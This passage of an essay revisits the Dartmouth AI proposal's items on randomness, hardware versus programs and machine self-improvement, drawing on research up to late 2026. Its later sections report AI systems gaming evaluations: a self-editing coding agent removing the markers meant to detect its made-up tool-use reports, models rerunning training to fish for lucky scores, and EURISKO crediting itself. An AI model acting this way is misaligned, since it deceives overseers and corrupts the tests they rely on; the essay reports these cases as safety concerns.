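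In practice, people already solve large 3-SAT problems another way. When a partial guest list leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat this one. He adds that, apart from code-breaking, he is running out of real-world problems for which anyone would still need P = NP.

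In November the two companies' models also proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations made up only of additions and multiplications. OpenAI then released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) grows, at best, as *n* to the power 9/4. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. For *n* = 1,000, the new exponent gives 5.6 million steps instead of a billion. These figures ignore constant factors, which can be large enough to make such a method useless for matrices of ordinary size. This is the kind of result that item 4 called for, because it gives both a method and a proof that no other method has a smaller exponent.

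Researchers disagree about what this means for P versus NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the October result, 95% after it and 96% after VP ≠ VNP. The matrix proof came next. He had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. His post of the next day, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), says he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

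Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient method fails, including every possible setting of a neural net's weights, and he sees no good approach. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) he explains that calculations restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the November proof doesn't carry over to P ≠ NP. That explanation is convincing, but his prediction about his lifetime is less so, since he admits that he failed to foresee how soon AI models would find proofs themselves. A reader of his December post also pointed out that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once looked similarly hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

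### Rochester's case for chance

Rochester's individual research plan contains the fullest argument for item 7. It addresses a problem he had worked on sporadically for about five years. A programmer normally gives a computer rules for every contingency, and the computer follows them exactly. Rochester thought that people solve familiar problems in much the same way. He borrowed a model from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, in which the brain builds "little engines" that simulate its surroundings. A situation calls up a goal, a possible action and an engine that predicts the action's result. If the prediction matches the goal, the person acts.

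This works as long as one's culture has supplied a solution. With an unsolved scientific problem, every reasonable action fails because the rules are slightly wrong, so the scientist has to do something that seems unreasonable by the culture's accumulated wisdom. Purely random trials would usually take too long, since only a tiny fraction of the possible actions are any good. Rochester concluded that the scientist needs a hunch, "something unexpected but not altogether reasonable". A fairly new problem might need only a little randomness, while one that has long resisted solution might need "a really bizarre deviation from traditional methods".

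The randomness also has to enter in the right place. Rochester expected that if a computer generated a random number once every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction, the result would be chaos until the machine tried something forbidden or happened to stop itself. Computer errors are unreasonable, as likely to hit the first digit of a number as the last, while people who are half asleep or slightly drunk tend to say things that almost make sense. He thought a small error of reasoning in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way. He simulated neuron nets partly to find out whether a machine could do the same, but the simulations had not shown how.

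The nearest practical approach Rochester knew of was an extension of the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a few thousand random experiments to get a rough answer. He suggested using the results to decide which factors to ignore, and then solving the simplified problem with ordinary mathematics.

He raised the obvious objection himself. Why not try the possibilities systematically, starting with the most promising? He had three replies:

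- Many scientists can work on a problem at once without all duplicating each other's efforts if they choose at random. Dividing up the work systematically would take "impossibly detailed communication".
- People who grow up in competition with others benefit from being unpredictable, as game theory recommends.
- A machine will probably need randomness to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer".

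The point about scientists is sound, because if ten of them each pick one of 1,000 approaches at random, there is a 96% chance that they all pick different ones. But only the point about programmers applies to a machine working alone, and in that case any order unrelated to the programmer's prejudices might work as well as a random one. Rochester conceded that nobody had proved randomness necessary, though he thought there was much evidence in its favour.

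### Where the saving comes from

A toy problem shows how much work guidance can save. A machine has to find a hidden string of 20 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27²⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) possible strings, so guessing at random at a billion strings a second would take over a trillion years on average.

Suppose instead that the machine starts with a random string. In each trial it changes one random character to a random symbol, and it keeps the change only if more characters are then correct. When *k* characters are wrong, a trial has a *k* in 20 chance of picking one of them and then a 1 in 27 chance of correcting it. The next improvement takes 540/*k* trials on average, which is about 27 at the start and 540 for the last character. The whole search takes about 1,900 trials.

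The score reduces the work because it shows how many characters are right. A yes-or-no test like the one in item 4 would reject a string with 19 correct characters just as it rejects a string with none. With only that test, the machine can't tell which changes to keep, and it again faces 4 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Ashby's homeostat had much the same trouble if all its units had to be stable at once. Chance isn't needed here, since a machine with the same score can try the 27 symbols at each position in turn and finish in at most 540 trials.

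Chance is more useful when the score is a poor guide, for instance when any single change lowers it but two changes together would raise it. A machine that accepts only improvements gets stuck there, and a random jump can free it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this general kind of guided random search on computer programs, with language models proposing the changes.

### Does efficient computation need chance?

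Controlled randomness also works on the wedding problem. In 1999 Uwe Schöning analysed a method that starts with a random guest list. It picks a condition that the list breaks, chooses one of the three people in it at random, and invites or disinvites that person. If 3n changes, where n is the number of people, don't produce an acceptable list, it starts again with a new random one. When an acceptable list exists, at least one of the three people in a broken condition must be wrongly invited or wrongly left out, so each change has at least a one in three chance of being right. The number of fresh starts needed grows roughly like (4/3)ⁿ. For 50 people this is about 2 million, compared with about 10¹⁵ lists for exhaustive search. The guidance comes from knowing which conditions a list breaks, in addition to whether the list is acceptable.

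But in 2011 Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder found a version that is almost as fast and uses no randomness. A similar advance came in November 2026 for the problem of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Researchers had long had a randomized method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the input. Aaronson reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song have matched it without randomness, using ideas that came almost entirely from an AI model.

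Most complexity theorists expect this to hold generally. They believe that P = BPP, which means that any yes-or-no problem a machine can solve efficiently with random choices and a small risk of error can also be solved efficiently without random choices. The main reason links item 7 back to item 4, because hard calculations would make chance unnecessary. If some function is hard enough to compute, one can use it to build a generator that stretches a short random string into a long one that efficient programs can't distinguish from a random one. If the short string consists of 30 zeros and ones, there are about a billion possibilities, and a machine can run the program with the generator's output for each of them and take the majority answer.

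Shannon's proof shows that hard functions exist, but the generator requires a specific one. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not supply it, so P = BPP could still not be proved this way in late November 2026. There is also some reason to be cautious about the hardness assumptions behind P = BPP. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed them alongside a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis as claims that nobody could be completely confident in. The strong form was disproved in October 2026, along with the ordinary hypothesis.

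Even a proof that P = BPP would not refute Rochester's points about teams and rivals. It would count against item 7 only if creative thinking is efficient calculation by a single machine.

### Chance in language models

A language model can search well with only a yes-or-no test, because its guesses are already good. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt a set of real software problems many times, choosing its words partly at random, and ran tests on each attempt. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. This is much like the controlled randomness that item 7 describes. But for many of the problems, the model's chance of success must have been close to zero, and repeating the attempt hardly helped. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of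 them.

More randomness does not reliably make a language model more original. A setting called temperature usually controls the randomness. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1, a program picks among them with those probabilities. At temperature 2, the probabilities become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues had a model write stories at different temperatures for *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). Higher temperatures went with slightly more novelty and a clearer rise in incoherence. That incoherence resembles the damage Rochester feared from random instructions, but it is much milder.

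Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, added randomness to the model's input. They trained small models on toy tasks, such as finding new pairs of related items in a network, and counted answers that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. During training, they put a random, meaningless string in front of each example. After training, a new random string was enough to produce a new answer, even when the model always chose its most probable next word. This worked about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. A plausible explanation is that the string fixes one idea before the answer begins, while temperature adds chance at every word. The method fits item 7's phrase "controlled randomness in otherwise orderly thinking", but the tasks were far simpler than what people usually call creative work.

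By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns rules that use addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It held that any such rule that stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere can be undone by another rule of this kind. Fable's counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Finding it was thus a well-defined problem on which guidance beat exhaustive search. It is harder to tell how much chance contributed, because a language model's guesses combine chance with what it has learned, and we can't separate the two from a single success.

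## Is the obstacle the machine or the program, and can machines improve themselves?

Item 1 opens with a consequence of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, that if any machine can do a job, someone can program an automatic calculator to simulate that machine. The computer was therefore the right kind of device, and only its speed, memory or programs could fall short. McCarthy and colleagues mainly blamed "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

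The Dartmouth proposal's claim that the main obstacle is programs rather than machine capacity matters for item 5, on self-improvement. If the claim is right, a machine that writes better programs could improve itself a great deal on the hardware it already has, but if capacity is the main obstacle, it would need more chips first.

### The case for better programs

McCarthy defended item 1 for decades. His doctoral student at Stanford, Hans Moravec (1976), wanted computers about a million times as powerful in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that even a billion times the power might not be enough with the ideas AI then had. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. In *Basic Questions*, part of a later guide for lay readers, he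 still thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough.

McCarthy had no such program to show. Better evidence for his view came from measurements of how much computation a fixed result takes. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that matching the winner of the 2012 image-recognition contest took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is faster than chips improved.

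### The case for bigger machines

Moravec had tried to make a computer see, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too weak to judge distances from two camera images in real time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. He attributed the slow progress of earlier decades to the computers in advanced AI and robotics systems, which stayed at about a million instructions a second while computers in general kept getting faster. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared that much computing power to an insect's brain.

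Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, drew a similar conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their programs, but simpler methods that could use more computation eventually performed better. A former Oxford researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) spent months designing vision systems by hand before a simple system with far more training computation outperformed them in 2021.

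The IBM 704, which the group at Dartmouth had considered for its chess project, could do about 12,000 additions a second. Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than 150 billion times as many, though at lower precision. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken the 704 about 50 trillion years. Even a small language model with a billion weights uses about two billion operations for each piece of text it writes. That would have taken the 704 two days, if its memory could have held the weights.

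So the methods that eventually worked could not have run on the computers of 1955, however skilled the programmers. McCarthy could still reply that some undiscovered program needs far less computation, and nobody has ruled that out. But the evidence so far supports Moravec. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the recent improvement in language models to larger scale and the rest to better algorithms.

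Programs and machines are also hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Tested at small scale, the inventions explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over older neural networks grows with the amount of computation, so a better program can be worth very little until the machine is big enough.

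### Four kinds of self-improvement

In item 5, McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement." They said that some schemes for doing this had been proposed and were "worth further study", but did not name them. They also thought it likely that the question could be studied abstractly. Researchers have since pursued at least four different things under this heading.

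Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored a position by adding up features, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It also looked a few moves ahead, assuming good play by both sides, and scored the positions it found there. The score from looking ahead was usually more reliable, so if a position scored 10 directly but 14 after looking ahead, the program raised the weights of features that favoured it in that position and lowered the weights of those that counted against it. One copy of the program adjusted its weights while playing another whose weights stayed fixed. If the first copy won, the second took over its weights. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. But Samuel had supplied the features, and the program could not invent new ones.

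Solomonoff's inductive inference machine builds new patterns out of successful old ones, and he wrote that it could also be programmed to work on "the problem of improving itself". In the early reports that led to his *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky also discussed how a machine could learn which methods suit which problems.

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb. It stored them in the same format as the concepts it studied, so one rule could examine another and write a variant of it. In 1981 EURISKO helped Lenat win a national tournament of a space-war game with an unusual fleet of many small, slow ships. Lenat had sorted through the program's ideas as it ran, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. One of EURISKO's rules got a high rating just by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' successes.

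Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is an example of the abstract study of self-improvement anticipated in item 5. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, code, goal and surroundings. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to look for other rewrites. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. Because the proof covers the option of continuing to search, Schmidhuber could prove that each change is the best choice available according to the machine's description. However, the machine can't make an improvement unless it can prove the benefit. Many useful changes have no proof, or none short enough to find, and a wrong description can make a harmful change look useful. Nobody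 has built a full version.

**A machine can help build its successor** without altering itself. It looks for better ways to train models, and its makers use them to train the next one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has carried out the post-training (the second round of training) of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Because Luna is smaller than Sol, this was competent engineering rather than a machine building its own superior.

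### Good's argument and a model of returns

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. The result, he wrote, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

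"Unquestionably" is too strong. A better machine is better at designing machines, but further improvements are harder to find because its predecessors have already made the easy ones. A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let software efficiency be the amount of work a program does on given hardware, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its efficiency.

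Efficiency doubles when total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the machine now works twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take, if the first takes six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 3 years |
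| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 27 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. At *r* = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so physical limits would have to end the process. At *r* = 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 near the middle, so Good could be right or wrong.

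One objection is that research also requires experiments, which need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If the chips stay the same, doubling the labour makes progress only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 1.22 times as long as the last, so progress slows. An explosion would need an *r* above 1.8.

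One reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a model of a given quality takes half the computation to train, the same chips can train twice as many, and research again goes twice as fast. This only works if experiments that use little computation are informative. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some of the most valuable inventions are visible only at large scale.

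Such inventions also distort the estimates of *r*, because companies kept enlarging their training runs while they measured the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months before, which leaves little time for the runs to grow. In his invented example, a company measures a gain in efficiency of about 3.3 times, but would have measured 2.5 times if it had kept the computation fixed. Because *r* is a ratio of growth rates, even that difference would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below the threshold.

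### Machines that work on AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes (Alexander Novikov and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. It also found a 23% speedup for a routine used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. This is the kind of self-improvement that Good described, but a 1% saving adds very little to the next round. The method also requires a test that a computer can score, much like the well-defined problems of item 4.

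The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proof with testing. Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent edited its own program, and the researchers tested each new version on software problems and kept the working ones in an archive as possible starting points for later edits. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on one set of problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The language model never changed, so the gains came from better tools and workflows. When the researchers asked for fewer made-up reports of tool use, one version removed the markers used to detect those reports.

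In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a new post-training method by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

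Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its result, which suggests that having the idea is only part of the difficulty. The test compared the models with a single human invention. It also measured only what a model can do alone, and a model that fails it can still save human researchers a great deal of time.

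### Is AI research already speeding up?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text before any post-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki thought a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself was conceivable as soon as 2027.

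METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The record doesn't show whether AI researchers or something else caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of human research and a backlog of computing power took effect at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Two broad indexes of capability also show no matching break, according to Techkoll's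 Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

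Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and once he counts that, AI's share falls below half. He inferred this from a model rather than from measurements of Anthropic's chips, but his correction does account for added computing power, which the 80% figure leaves out.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's result and works out how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Anthropic's staff informally report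 a speed-up of about twelve times. On these figures, a tenfold speed-up in writing and thinking only doubles the pace of progress, largely because machine capacity limits the rest.

### Why self-improvement became a safety concern

Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People can test each model before they let it help build the next, but testing takes time, and faster progress leaves less time for it. If a model that games its tests chooses the training data and writes the tests for its successor, the fault can spread, and people then have to find it in a more capable system. People found EURISKO's self-crediting rule and Fable 5's fishing for lucky runs by reading through the results, which gets harder as machines run more of the experiments.

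Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for AI-driven research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR more cautiously judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

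Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to propose that each company commit not to train past an agreed loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but points out that the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, which can be a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best ones. If the same is true of the leading companies' models,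 a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.
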